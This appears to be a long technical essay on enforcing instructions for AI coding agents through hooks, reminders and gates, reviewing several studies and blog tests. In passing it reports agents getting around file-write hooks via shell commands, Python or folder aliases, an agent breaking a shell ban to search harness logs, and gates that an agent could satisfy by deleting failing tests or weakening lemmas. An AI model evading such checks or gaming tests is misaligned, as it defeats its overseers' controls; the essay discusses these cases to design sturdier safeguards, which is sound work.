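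Some personal agents have a heartbeat, meaning the harness calls the model at regular intervals and prompts it to look for anything that needs attention. A heartbeat suits instructions with no single event that software could detect, such as "tell me if the Lisbon trip starts to look unrealistic". The schedule ensures that the model runs, but the model still has to recognise what is due. A heartbeat every 30 minutes runs the model 48 times a day, and the model learns of a change 15 minutes late on average, even if it never overlooks one. More frequent calls shorten the delay but also create more chances for false alarms. In PM-Bench, automatic nudges every 30 simulated minutes more than doubled the number of wrong actions.

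When software can detect an event, triggering on that event also works much better than triggering on a schedule. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) gives the example of bots that periodically check a project for outdated packages and propose updates. A coding agent may add an old package and run code that depends on it within minutes, long before the bot's next check. The paper's tool, also called YUL, checks the version when the agent tries to write it.

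### Three versions of the same instruction

A hook can insert text, run a command or refuse an action. "Run the tests after every edit" can take any of these forms. The simplest is a reminder:

```
after a call to Edit or Write:
    add to the context: "You changed a file. Run npm test now."
```

The harness inserts this reminder after every matching edit, but the model decides whether to run the tests. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude reads such text as plain text. After 100 matching edits, the context will contain 100 reminders, but the model may have run the tests any number of times.

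*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) describes a hook that runs before each call to the model. It searches the last six messages for phrases such as "git diff" or "the fix is complete", which suggest that the agent is about to submit its work. If the agent doesn't seem to have run the failing test, the hook inserts a reminder to run it. The prompt already contained this rule, but only once, at the start. With the hook, the score on the tasks used to develop the harness rose from 62.5 to 72.5.

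The second version runs the tests itself:

```
after a call to Edit or Write:
    run npm test
    if any test fails:
        add the test output to the context
```

In Claude Code, the settings for this hook would look like this:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PostToolUse": [{
      "matcher": "Edit|Write",
      "hooks": [{
        "type": "command",
        "command": ".claude/hooks/run-tests.sh"
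      }]
    }]
  }
}
```

A hook that runs the tests after every edit works whether or not the model follows the rule on its own, but it doesn't control how the model responds to a failure. It can also slow the work down. If an agent renames something across twelve files with twelve edits and the tests take eleven minutes, the hook adds more than two hours. Most of those runs would report failures that later edits would fix anyway.

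The third version is a gate:

```
before a shell command that contains "git commit":
    if any file has changed since the tests last passed:
        refuse, with the message "Run npm test first."
```

This hook doesn't run the tests, and the agent could stop work without ever committing. It also enforces a slightly different rule from the instruction, since the agent can make twelve edits and then run the tests once. That is probably what many teams wanted the instruction to achieve. The hook guarantees only that no command it recognises as a commit will succeed unless the tests have passed since the last change. The agent might meet that condition by fixing the code or by deleting the failing test.

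### What a pattern misses and what it catches by mistake

Pocock claims his hook makes the wrong command "impossible to run". His script checks only whether a line of the command begins with "npm", so `cd app && npm install` would still run. The script would also block the harmless `npm --version`.

The table below shows the same problem for "delete nothing until I approve", using invented patterns and commands. One pattern blocks any shell command that contains "rm" followed by a space (`rm` is the usual command for deleting files), and the other blocks commands that begin that way.

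| Invented command | Deletes files? | Pattern: contains "rm " | Pattern: begins with "rm " |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm old.log` | Yes | Blocked | Blocked |
| `cd build && rm old.log` | Yes | Blocked | Missed |
| `find . -name "*.log" -delete` | Yes | Missed | Missed |
| `git clean -fd` | Yes | Missed | Missed |
| `git commit -m "Confirm orders by email"` | No | False alarm | Allowed |
| `npm run transform data.csv` | No | False alarm | Allowed |
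| `npm test` | No | Allowed | Allowed |

The second pattern removes both false alarms but misses another deletion. A longer list of patterns would catch more of these commands but could never be complete, because an agent can write and run a program that deletes files.

The same gap appeared in a published tool. *Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) tested hooks meant to keep agents from writing certain files before they had written the tests. The hooks applied only to the Edit and Write tools. Fawcett later reported that agents could get around them with shell commands, Python code, a folder name with different capitalization, or an alias for the folder, and withdrew the claim that the hooks were "unbypassable".

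A hook can avoid many of these gaps by checking the result instead of the action. Anthropic suggests scanning the project for changed files at the end of each turn, or after every shell command, which finds an edit however the agent made it. This works well for a rule about running tests but is too late for a rule about deletion, which is safer to enforce at a point that every deletion must pass through. For example, an administrator could run the agent under an account that lacks permission to delete files. In Dhuri's study, the gate sat between the agent and the online service and blocked every forbidden request on its list. Anthropic advises using its permission system for strict prohibitions, because a hook's filter on shell commands is only "best-effort".

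### Rules without an exact test

Many instructions are too vague for software to check directly. A hook can't determine whether an agent has obeyed "keep functions simple", so a team has to choose a substitute rule, such as a limit of 40 lines per function. The limit is easy to enforce, but it blocks a long, simple function that lists settings and permits a dense 20-line one. An agent can also satisfy it by splitting one clear function into three confusing ones.

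*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) gives an idea of how many rules software can check. It found 6,552 explicit instructions with observable effects in instruction files from 268 code projects. A language model helped write scripts to measure 62.9% of them. The share among all instructions must be lower, because vague ones were already excluded. A gate also has to check a rule before the action happens, so a script that measures a finished commit may not work as one.

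The scripts could be applied to agents' real commits for 2,053 instructions, and the average compliance rate was 59.8%. Agents followed most instructions either always or never. A team might therefore measure compliance first and build hooks only for the rules that need enforcement.

A hook can also use a language model to make its decision. In Claude Code, a prompt hook sends the event and a question to a small Claude model, which answers yes or no. An agent hook, still experimental, lets the model read files and run commands before it answers. Both hooks fire deterministically, but their answers depend on a model's judgement.

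Such a judge has some advantages over the working agent, because its context is short and includes the rule, and it has to answer a direct question about the rule. TriggerBench's recall results suggest that this is much easier than recalling the rule unprompted. But the judge's errors add up over a session. Suppose it catches 90% of overcomplicated functions and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones. If 10 of 100 new functions are overcomplicated, it will flag nine of those and four or five of the other 90. About a third of the flags would be wrong, and the agent would rewrite good code in response.

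### Hooks that fail, time out or loop

A broken hook often looks the same as a working hook that has no reason to block anything. The hook that Fawcett distributed with *Rebuild Dossier* crashed every time it ran. Claude Code treats the resulting exit code as a non-blocking error, so the hook enforced nothing until Fawcett repaired it in September 2026. All the refusals in Fawcett's experiments came from a different hook in the test software.

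*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) reports a similar mistake. Early runs labelled "hook-on" never loaded the hook because the settings file had the wrong structure, though the final results come from runs made after the repair. A low rate of refusals is therefore weak evidence that an agent is behaving well, since the gate may not be running. To check a gate, a developer has to attempt the forbidden action and confirm that it is refused.

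A gate could refuse everything when its handler crashes, but then a typo in the script would stop all work. That may be acceptable for payments but not for a rule about package managers.

Hooks also slow the agent down, and the harness limits how long they may run. By default, Claude Code allows most handlers ten minutes and prompt hooks 30 seconds, so the eleven-minute test suite would not finish inside a hook unless the user raised the limit.

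A hook that runs at the end of a turn can trap the agent in a loop. If the hook requires passing tests and they fail because a server is down, the agent can't fix them, and the hook will keep sending it back to work. Claude Code overrides such a hook after it has blocked the agent from finishing eight times in a row without progress, a limit users can raise. The override ends the loop but lets the agent finish with failing tests.

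### Results with and without enforcement

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, built a small language for writing enforced rules and tested it on several kinds of agent. A rule names a trigger, any conditions to check, and what to enforce. In this format, "delete nothing until I approve" could become:

```
rule @approve_deletion
trigger PythonREPL
check is_destructive_cmd
enforce user_inspection
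end
```

The agent runs code with a tool called PythonREPL. Before each use, AgentSpec calls a short function, `is_destructive_cmd`, that checks the code for deletion commands. If it finds one, AgentSpec asks the user whether to proceed. A rule can instead stop the agent, run a fixed action, or have the model reconsider its plan, though this last option leaves the outcome to the model again.

The clearest comparison with and without rules used an agent that controls a robot arm in household tasks. The agent carried out hazardous instructions in nine of ten categories without AgentSpec, at rates of up to 78.57%, and in none with it. It also completed fewer safe tasks with AgentSpec, 54.26% compared with 58.62%. Rules of this kind can be expected to block some safe tasks. One of them stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything that isn't on a list of things that may get wet, so it would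 also stop the robot from watering a plant missing from the list.

For the agent that writes code, the researchers wrote one rule for each of 25 kinds of risk. The abstract reports that AgentSpec prevented unsafe code in over 90% of cases, but the rules flagged 333 of the agent's 422 attempts to run code, or 79%. The figure rises to 91% without two categories in which the researchers found that the agent's code didn't contain the intended flaw. They reviewed the flagged code by hand and let 58 of the 333 attempts proceed as harmless, so about one alarm in six was false, even though every request in the test was risky. Ordinary work contains far more harmless code, so the share of false alarms would probably be higher there.

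Checking the rules took about 3 milliseconds for the code agent, whose runs lasted 25 seconds on average. This doesn't include the time a user takes to answer, which is probably the main delay when a rule asks for approval.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, a 2024 reasoning model, write the rules. This approach relies on a model's judgement only when the rule is written, and a person can review the rule before it takes effect. On new examples, o1's rules caught 87.26% of the risky code. Some were too narrow, such as a rule on sensitive files that recognised only the files named in o1's examples. Others were too broad. For the guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring.

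YUL provides a more recent comparison, using a hook that blocks outdated packages and suggests the latest version. Sharma and colleagues gave two agents 60 programming tasks, running each task three times with the hook and three times without it. They excluded runs in which the agent didn't add the expected package.

| | Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | OpenCode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an outdated version, no hook | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |
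| First chose an outdated version, with hook | 42 of 144 (29%) | 54 of 148 (36%) |
| Outdated choices that ended on the latest version | 39 of 42 (93%) | 52 of 54 (96%) |

The agents made the mistake about as often with the hook as without it, but the hook corrected the result, which was all the rule required.

Two of Opus's three remaining failures came from a section of the file that YUL couldn't read. In the third, Opus kept an older version for compatibility, which can be the right choice. For example, one task involved software for a very old version of Java, and without YUL both agents usually chose an older package that would still run on it. A gate that always requires the latest version would reject that choice as if it were a mistake. The study scored the version number but didn't report whether the finished project worked.

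Both of DeepSeek's failures happened because it treated the hook as untrustworthy. YUL recommended versions released after DeepSeek's training data ends, and in 11 runs the model flagged the message as a possible planted instruction. It usually accepted the suggestion anyway, sometimes after looking up the release. Opus never flagged the message this way. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the harnesses. Claude Code labels the message as coming from a hook, and its system prompt instructs the model to treat hook feedback as the user's, while OpenCode returned the same text as an unexplained error. This explanation is plausible, but each harness ran a different model, so the experiment can't separate the harness's effect from the model's.

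### When the check is exact

Mathematical proof is close to the ideal case for a gate, because a program can decide whether a proof is correct. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes Aria, a system that uses Claude Code with Opus 4.7 to write proofs for Coq, a program that checks each step. Aria had to prove 4,257 lemmas (intermediate theorems) from Iris, a library for reasoning about programs that do several things at once.

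Aria's hooks run at three points. Before an edit, they block any change that imports new material or marks a proof as finished without proving it. Before a shell command, they block deletions and attempts to build the project. At the end of each turn, Coq checks the file and a separate program checks its style. If Coq rejects the proof, the harness sends the agent the line that failed and what remained to be proved, and the agent tries again, up to 30 times.

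Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas. It proved 79.2% of them on the first attempt and needed at most 28 retries for any of the rest. Earlier systems had proved between 12% and 48% of their theorems, but they used older models and were tested on different theorems.

Kan and colleagues didn't run Aria without its hooks, so the result doesn't show how much the hooks contributed. The 79.2% can't replace that comparison, because an agent without the hooks could have run Coq itself and corrected its errors before finishing. Aria prevented this by banning the agent from building the project.

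The gate can keep incorrect proofs out, but it can't ensure that a model finds correct ones. In a smaller test with the same hooks, the open model Kimi K2.6 proved all 40 lemmas with short proofs, although it took about seven times as long as Opus. On proofs longer than about 50 lines, it often used up all 30 retries and failed.

Even an exact check has to test the right thing. Coq accepts any file whose proofs are valid, so an agent could pass by deleting the lemma it was meant to prove or replacing it with an easier one. Aria therefore also checks that every original lemma remains unchanged. A gate that requires passing tests needs similar protection, such as a check that the agent hasn't removed or weakened any tests.

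### Choosing between text, a reminder, a command and a gate

The choice between text and a trigger depends first on whether software can detect when the instruction applies. If it can't, the instruction has to stay in text, perhaps with a model-judged hook as a second check. "Answer in British spelling" also belongs in text, because it applies to everything the agent writes and there is no particular moment for a reminder.

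Software that can detect when an action is due can sometimes carry it out too. Formatting a file after an edit needs no judgement, so a command should do it. The command should be quick and harmless to repeat, because it will also run when the pattern matches by mistake. Other actions need judgement, such as updating the user guide after a change to the menus. A hook can trigger a reminder of the rule when the menus change, but the model has to update the guide.

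A gate suits an action that must not happen until a condition is met, if software can check that condition. Its false refusals are worth accepting when a violation would be hard or impossible to reverse. If only a person can decide whether the condition is met, the gate should prompt that person to decide.

| Instruction | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Answer in British spelling | Text |
| Keep functions simple | Text, perhaps with a limit on length |
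| Update the user guide when the menus change | Reminder after edits to the menu files |
| Format each file after editing it | Command after each edit |
| Run the tests after every edit | Command if the tests are fast, otherwise a gate before each commit |
| Check the build every ten minutes | Scheduled command |
| Delete nothing until I approve | Gate that asks the user, backed by file permissions |

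An instruction can also go in more than one place. A team with a gate on commits should probably keep "Run npm test before committing" in its instruction file, since an agent that follows the text won't waste a step on a blocked commit, and the text still applies if the gate breaks.

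## Trials of reminders inserted from outside the model

A hook can insert a reminder to run the tests every time an agent edits a file, but the reminder only helps if the model then runs them. A trial of reminders therefore has to compare what the model does after the reminder with what it does after a different reminder or none.

### OpenDev's reminders

The coding agent OpenDev relies heavily on reminders. Its maker's paper, *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, gives the example of an agent with an instruction in its system prompt to run the tests after every edit. The agent does so for the first few turns, but after 20 tool calls it stops without saying so. The paper reports that this kind of failure occurred consistently in sessions of more than 15 tool calls.

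To counter it, ordinary code checks the conversation for eight conditions between the model's tool calls.

| What the code detects | What the reminder asks for |
|---|---|
| A tool call failed and the agent didn't retry | A fix suited to the type of error |
| Five or more reads in a row | Stop exploring and act |
| The agent retries an action the user refused | Don't try it again |
| The agent stops with items left on its to-do list | Finish the listed items |
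| The agent keeps working after finishing the list | Wrap up |
| The user approved a plan but the agent hasn't followed it | Carry out the plan, restated in the reminder |
| A helper agent's results are unused | Use them in the answer |
| The agent finishes without a message | Summarise the outcome |

None of these conditions covers an edit made without a test run, so OpenDev would catch the failure in its own example only if running the tests were an item on the to-do list.

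When a condition holds, the harness adds a short message, labeled as coming from the user, to the end of the context immediately before the next call to the model. According to the paper, the user label produced "noticeably higher compliance" than the system messages used in early experiments. The paper gives no compliance rates or number of runs with this claim. It also describes OpenDev's error-recovery messages as system messages in one place and user messages in another, so it's unclear how consistently OpenDev uses the user label.

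The harness limits how many times it sends each type of reminder. It sends at most three for a series of related errors and two for an unfinished to-do list, and it sends some reminders only once. After that, it accepts the model's decision. Before OpenDev had these limits, some reminders fired at every step and the agent got stuck responding to them. If the agent tries to finish with to-do items left, the harness rejects the attempt and lists what remains, but after two reminders the agent can stop with work undone.

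The paper also claims that "read the file again" leads to recovery more often than a generic "try again", and that a reminder on every turn becomes noise and lowers compliance. Both are plausible lessons from building a product, but the paper gives no figures for either, so they don't show how much a reminder helps.

### Making the model judge every skill

*How to Make Claude Code Skills Activate Reliably*, a post on the developer Spence's blog, reports small tests of three ways to get Claude Haiku 4.5 to open the right skills. The four skills covered parts of SvelteKit, a framework for building websites. Spence used Anthropic's API to simulate Claude Code and sent each of five requests ten times with each hook.

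All three hooks ran when the user's message arrived. The simple hook added an instruction for Claude to use any skill whose keywords matched the request. The "forced evaluation" hook added an instruction to write yes or no for each skill, open every skill marked yes, and only then start work. The third hook used a separate Claude model to choose the skills, then added an instruction for the working model to open them.

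| Request | Skills needed | Simple instruction | Forced evaluation | Separate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a page with a blog-post form | 3 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Load and list products | 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Handle a contact form | 2 | 10% | 40% | 100% |
| Write remote functions | 1 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Build a counter | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Overall, as reported | | 20% | 84% | 80% |

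Spence reports an overall rate of 10 successes in 50 trials for the simple instruction, but the rows above it add up to 20 in 50, or 40%. Even 40% is far below the 84% for forced evaluation, but the 50 trials covered only five requests. Leaving out just one of them, the contact form, would raise the forced evaluation rate to 95%.

In a later test, described in *Measuring Claude Code Skill Activation With Sandboxed Evals*, Spence ran the real Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 requests, each calling for one of the same four skills. He ran the whole set twice with each of the three hooks and twice without any, and added a new version that used Claude Code's built-in prompt hook.

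| Hook | Correct skill opened, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 22 | 11 of 22 |
| Simple instruction | 13 of 22 | 11 of 22 |
| Built-in prompt hook | 12 of 22 | 9 of 22 |
| Forced evaluation | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Separate model | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |

This comparison is controlled, because the model, skills and requests stayed the same while the hook changed. It shows a large benefit from forced evaluation and none from the simple instruction. A perfect score in 44 independent trials would still be consistent with a true rate of about 93%. These trials weren't independent, because each request appeared twice, so the true rate is even less certain.

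The test was also easier than ordinary work. Claude received one message in a fresh session, so no long conversation could weaken the reminder and no unfinished task competed with it. Claude could use only the tool that opens skills and had a 20-second time limit.

Spence then compared the two successful hooks on 24 harder requests, five of which needed no skill. Forced evaluation got 18 right and the separate model got 16. Forced evaluation led only because it handled all five no-skill requests correctly, while the separate model recommended a skill for four of them. On the other 19 requests, the separate model did slightly better, with 15 correct compared with 13. Spence prefers forced evaluation because it raised no false alarms, which is reasonable, but five requests are very few to base that choice on.

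Spence thinks forced evaluation works because it makes Claude commit itself. Once Claude has written "yes" beside a skill, it tends to open that skill. The hook is also much longer than the simple instruction, uses words such as "MANDATORY", includes a worked example and asks a direct question about every skill. TriggerBench's recall questions and Jiang and colleagues' tests of skill selection both suggest that models do much better when asked directly, so the question might account for most of the effect even without any sense of commitment. Testing this would require a trial that changed only one of these features.

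The requests that Claude missed without a hook fit this explanation. In Spence's tests, Claude nearly always opened the right skill when the request contained a distinctive term from it, such as `$state`. It did so 20% to 40% of the time for more general questions, and almost never for indirect ones such as "My component re-renders too much". Spence concludes that Claude does something close to keyword matching. However, the forced evaluation hook led Claude to the right skill for all 22 requests with the same wording, so it could make the connection when prompted to check.

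### When the model ignores the reminder

In March 2026, after months of using the forced evaluation hook, Spence noticed that Claude had started ignoring its instructions. The hook ran and its text reached the context, but Claude went straight to the task. *How to Make Claude Code Follow Hook Instructions* quotes four of Spence's complaints from his session logs between 17 and 20 March, including "why are you not following the prompt in the hook?"

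These logs show that a model can ignore a reminder it received, but not how often this happens. Spence didn't rerun his tests. He also cites other users' complaints of degraded performance from around 17 March, which might point to a change in the model or the service. Claude is unlikely to have grown used to the reminder over those months, because a model doesn't carry experience from one session to the next unless the harness supplies it or someone retrains the model.

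As a remedy, Spence added a rule to his CLAUDE.md file telling Claude to prioritize hook instructions. He reported that the rule and the hook together worked better than the hook alone, though Claude still occasionally skipped the evaluation. He based this on about a week of ordinary use, without counting successes and failures.

All three posts report one developer's work on one set of skills, and other small tests have found the opposite. In Seleznov's test, adding hooks reportedly halved the rate at which Claude opened a skill. A hook's effect evidently depends on its wording and on what else is in the context, so a team should test its own hook before relying on it.

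### Notes delivered without a request

Spence's hooks prompted the model to look for something, but a harness can instead deliver the relevant text itself. *Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026) compared the two approaches in a trial that asked Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5, to add a feature to Apache Camel, a large open-source project.

In one run, a memory store held four notes that would help with the task, including the location of certain code and a warning about one file. The agent had working tools for searching the store and instructions encouraging it to use them, but it made no memory calls in 114 turns.

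In three other runs, software delivered the same notes, using hooks in two runs and a proxy in the third. A proxy is a program that sits between the agent and the model and adds text to requests. All three agents then used the memory tools. In one hook run, the agent's first three tool calls opened the three notes it had seen listed. In the other, the agent searched once, about 17 seconds after the start, then worked from the text it had received. The agent in the proxy run read a note, deleted it when its own changes made the note obsolete, and saved a new one.

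The contrast is striking, but it compares only one run without delivery to three with it. If delivery made no difference and three of the four agents happened to use the notes, there would still be a one-in-four chance that the agent that didn't use them was the one without delivery. Five runs in which the store started empty add a little more support. Agents in those runs saved at most one note each, even though the project's instruction files mentioned memory 32 times.

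The notes also didn't affect whether the agent succeeded. All 12 runs in this part of the study passed the tests, including three without any memory tools. The two runs with hooks took 95 and 102 turns and cost $5.22 and $6.09, while the agent that never opened its notes took 114 turns and cost $6.23. Saha doesn't claim a reliable saving and estimates that measuring one would take 15 to 20 runs per condition. Saha, who developed the memory tool, published the logs so that others could check the results.

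The warning about a particular file was tied to an event: the hook delivered it when the agent first touched that file, about 20 seconds into one run and seven minutes into the other. In 75 logged checks across the two runs, notes appeared only when their conditions were met. This is good evidence that the software worked as designed, but it doesn't show that the notes were useful.

The notes also contained facts rather than rules. An agent that overlooks a note about where some code is can still search for the code, as one of the two agents did when the relevant note hadn't fitted in the delivered list. It has no such fallback if it overlooks a rule like "delete nothing until I approve".

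### Delivery over 138 compactions

Saha also tested delivery over a much longer session, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 audited 64 files. Each agent saw ten invented facts, such as a code for a build freeze, only once, in a file that the researcher then deleted. One agent had no memory store, while a hook restated all ten facts to the other after every compaction.

In both runs, the first summary lost every fact. Without the store, 106 of 108 summaries contained none of the facts. With the store, the hook delivered all ten facts after each of 138 compactions, but the summaries did not reliably include them. Most summaries from the fourth to the 66th did, but the last 72 left them out.

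Both agents' final reports contained all ten facts. The agent without a store recovered them by searching the harness's log files with shell commands, although the prompt for each phase of the audit prohibited shell use. It ran 260 shell commands in all.

The ban may often have been missing from the context, so the violations don't clearly show that repeating an instruction failed. The harness restated the ban only at the start of each phase, and there were 108 compactions across 18 phases, an average of six per phase. The agent first used the shell after 15 summaries. Saha didn't report whether the ban was in the context when each command ran. Restating the ban after every compaction might have helped, and removing the shell tool would have prevented the violations.

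### When a reminder comes and what it says

OpenDev and Spence changed several features of their reminders at once. Leins and colleagues varied timing and content separately in 1,200 of their conversations with a simulated student with ADHD.

The four models that played the student also rated each set of four messages from 0 to 3 on 18 symptoms, for a maximum total of 54. Under fixed timing, the software inserted a reminder after the second, fourth and sixth ratings. Under adaptive timing, it inserted one whenever the total differed from that conversation's first rating by about 4.3 points or more.

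The inserted text was either the full description of the role or a two-sentence reminder to follow the role in the system prompt. In a third version, tested only with adaptive timing, another model compared recent ratings with the earlier ones and wrote an instruction about the symptoms that had faded. Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply.

| Reminder | Timing | Average score, first to last rating | Reduction in rate of decline |
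|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.5 to 7.6 | |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 26.9 to 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | Adaptive | 26.6 to 10.6 | 27% |
| Full role | Fixed | 26.3 to 13.2 | 35% |
| Full role | Adaptive | 26.2 to 12.9 | 38% |
| Faded symptoms | Adaptive | 26.6 to 18.9 | 87% |

(The last column covers the period after the second rating, when reminders could first have an effect.)

Every kind of reminder slowed the decline, but none stopped it. Restating the full role worked better than pointing back to it (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple tests). The difference was modest, at 0.28 points per rating, and wasn't significant when the researchers analysed strong and moderate versions of the role separately. Adaptive timing had no clear advantage over fixed timing (p = 0.77).

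Adaptive timing also used more reminders. The fixed schedule always used three, while the adaptive versions typically used four full descriptions or five short reminders. The researchers point out that an adaptive reminder comes only after the model has drifted from its role, whereas a fixed one can come sooner.

Timing may still matter for an instruction like "run the tests after every edit". Leins and colleagues tested whether it helps to detect drift before sending a reminder, not whether a reminder works better when a particular action is due. A student role applies to every reply, so it has no equivalent of the edit.

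The instruction about faded symptoms had by far the largest effect, but the reason is uncertain. It gave the model new information about its recent behaviour, came from an extra model that had read the conversation, and was specific to the situation. It also targeted the same 18 symptoms the researchers used to score the outcome, so it may have improved the scores without making the model play the student more convincingly. Leins and colleagues treat this part of the study as exploratory for these reasons.

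The effects also faded quickly. When reminders repeated the full role on a fixed schedule, the average score rose by 0.82 points in intervals with a reminder and fell by 5.19 in intervals without one. The steep decline before the first reminder inflates the second figure, but scores continued to rise and fall in this pattern afterwards. A reminder that disappears after one reply seems to need frequent repetition.

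Any new text near the end of the context might have some effect, whatever its content. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested this with placebos in long coding sessions. In ten sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, a judge model gave the most successful placebo, an exchange about unit conversions, an average score of 2.00. The average was 2.99 when an instruction about the agent's identity and the format of its shell commands appeared both at the start and just before the test question. Giving the instruction with a worked example scored 0.91 points higher than the placebo (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.02). The content of the reminder therefore mattered, and plain repetition did about as well as adding an example.

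The closing reminder in *Did You Forget What I Asked?* referred to the rules without restating them, and its effect was much less certain.

### Training a model to act as if reminded

Reminders depend on a harness to insert them. Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that dependence in *OPRD* (On-Policy Reminder Distillation) by training a model to behave without reminders as it would with them. In distillation, one model learns to imitate another's outputs, and "on-policy" means that the imitating model learns from its own attempts at a task.

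The method starts with two identical copies of a model, a student and a teacher. The student attempts a coding task without reminders. If its code passes the tests, training makes the student more likely to repeat what it did.

If the code fails, software writes one global reminder and a set of local ones. The global reminder describes the failed tests, and the teacher sees it throughout. Each local reminder concerns one tool result, and the teacher sees it only for the decision that follows that result. For example, if an edit failed because the text to replace appeared in several places, the local reminder is to retry with a longer passage.

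The teacher doesn't redo the task. It reads the student's attempt with the reminders added and, at each point, calculates the probability of every possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, although the student still sees no reminder. The measure of the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) ),

where p(v) is the student's probability for a token v, q(v) is the teacher's, and the sum covers the 100 tokens that either model considers most likely.

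In a simplified example with two options, suppose the student gives an 80% probability to editing another file and 20% to running the tests. With a reminder, the teacher gives them 10% and 90%. The divergence is 0.8 ln 8 + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. If training moves the student to 30% and 70%, the divergence falls to about 0.15. At zero, the student would give each option the same probability as the reminded teacher does.

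Luo and colleagues trained two small open models from the Qwen3.5 family, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Before distillation, they trained both models first on successful coding sessions, then on 2,000 examples of following reminders. After each stage, they tested the models without reminders on three benchmarks of real programming tasks.

| Training so far | Tasks solved, 4B model | Tasks solved, 9B model |
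|---|---|---|
| None of these stages | 36.6% | 44.4% |
| Successful coding sessions | 39.3% | 47.9% |
| Examples of following reminders | 41.6% | 50.5% |
| Reminder distillation | 47.9% | 55.9% |

The paper's headline gain of 11.3 points for the smaller model includes all three stages. The distillation stage added 6.3 points for the smaller model and 5.4 for the larger one. On 200 other tasks, errors in the smaller model's working process fell from 446 to 378 after training on coding sessions, then to 222 after distillation. These errors included ignoring a tool's error message and changing code unrelated to the task.

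These controlled comparisons between stages of training don't fully isolate the effect of the reminders, because the distillation stage also trains the student on its own successes. The closest test of their effect reduced the reminders' influence without removing it, by giving the successes four times as much weight as the failures with reminders. This lowered the smaller model's result from 47.9% to 46.3%.

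### How often a small model follows a reminder

Luo and colleagues also tested ordinary reminders inserted while the model worked. These raised the share of tasks the untrained 4B model solved from 36.6% to 39.2%. The model followed only 45.8% of the reminders, even though each arrived at the relevant moment. After training on examples of following reminders, it followed 77.1%.

A well-timed reminder can therefore still fail more than half the time. A larger model might do better, but Luo and colleagues tested this only on the 4B model. Training brought the improvement to 77.1%, but it used the same broad kinds of reminder as the test.

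Training also made run-time reminders more useful. After being trained to follow reminders, the 4B model solved about 46.5% of tasks with them, 4.9 points more than without them. The distilled model solved 47.9% without reminders. Part of the 4.9-point gain came from global reminders, which describe test failures from an earlier attempt, so an agent wouldn't have that information on its first attempt at a task.

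Distillation could reduce the need for reminders about mistakes that many agents make, such as ignoring an error message. All 32 kinds of local reminder concern mistakes of this sort. The paper doesn't test whether the training makes a model better at following new standing instructions, such as a rule that a team has just written. Most users also can't retrain the model they use, but they can change the text of a reminder in a minute.

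### What reminders cost

Added tokens are the easiest drawback of reminders to measure. Each insertion of Saha's ten facts added about 240 tokens, for a total of about 34,000 over the session. A 20-token reminder after each of 100 edits would add 2,000 tokens, which is small compared with the tool results in a typical coding session.

Saha's run with the memory store cost 36% more than the one without it, but the difference can't be attributed to these deliveries. The agent with the store went through more compactions and became confused about its task, inventing a "Phase 52" in an audit with 16 phases. It also had to read files in smaller pieces, because Claude Code stops a session whose context keeps filling up again soon after compaction, and the memory tools took up enough of the context to make it fill up sooner.

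Responding to a reminder can use more time and tokens than the reminder itself. In Spence's sandboxed test, forced evaluation took 10.7 seconds on average, compared with 8.7 without a hook, because Claude had to write a judgement on each of the four skills. With the 83 auditing skills that Gao and colleagues collected, Claude would have to write 83 judgements after every message, or about 1,250 tokens at 15 tokens each, even when the message needed no skill. Having a separate model choose the skills took 6.4 seconds but produced more false alarms.

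Leins and colleagues' specific instructions required even more computation, since four models rated the conversation every four messages and another wrote the correction. That may be acceptable for a role-playing study, but a rule about running tests needs much less, because a script can detect an edit with almost no computation.

Reminders can also distract the model, but this is harder to measure. Before OpenDev limited its reminders, its agent got stuck responding to them, and some users of Anthropic's chat products complained that Claude kept discussing the long-conversation reminder. Neither account includes a comparison showing how often this happens. The closest controlled evidence comes from Xiang's attention boost, which had a similar side effect but didn't involve a reminder.

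There is little evidence on whether models habituate to reminders, meaning that they pay less attention to ones they see often. OpenDev's paper says they do but gives no figures. When Leins and colleagues used five reminders instead of three, adherence to the role declined slightly less. But they ran those conversations separately, and each reminder disappeared after one reply, so copies never built up in the context. In a coding session where the reminders remain, an agent that ignores ten of them also leaves ten examples of doing so, which might encourage it to ignore the next, though no trial here tests this.

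There is better evidence that badly aimed reminders cause false alarms. In PM-Bench's controlled comparison, regular nudges more than doubled the number of wrong actions. Spence's comparison is tiny but also supports this, since the hook that recommended skills for unrelated questions led to errors that did not occur with forced evaluation.

A reminder can also become outdated. Saha's system checks whether a file has changed since someone wrote the note attached to it, and adds a warning if it has. Most standing instructions aren't tied to a file that can be checked this way, so a hook could keep repeating "delete nothing until I approve" after the user has approved.
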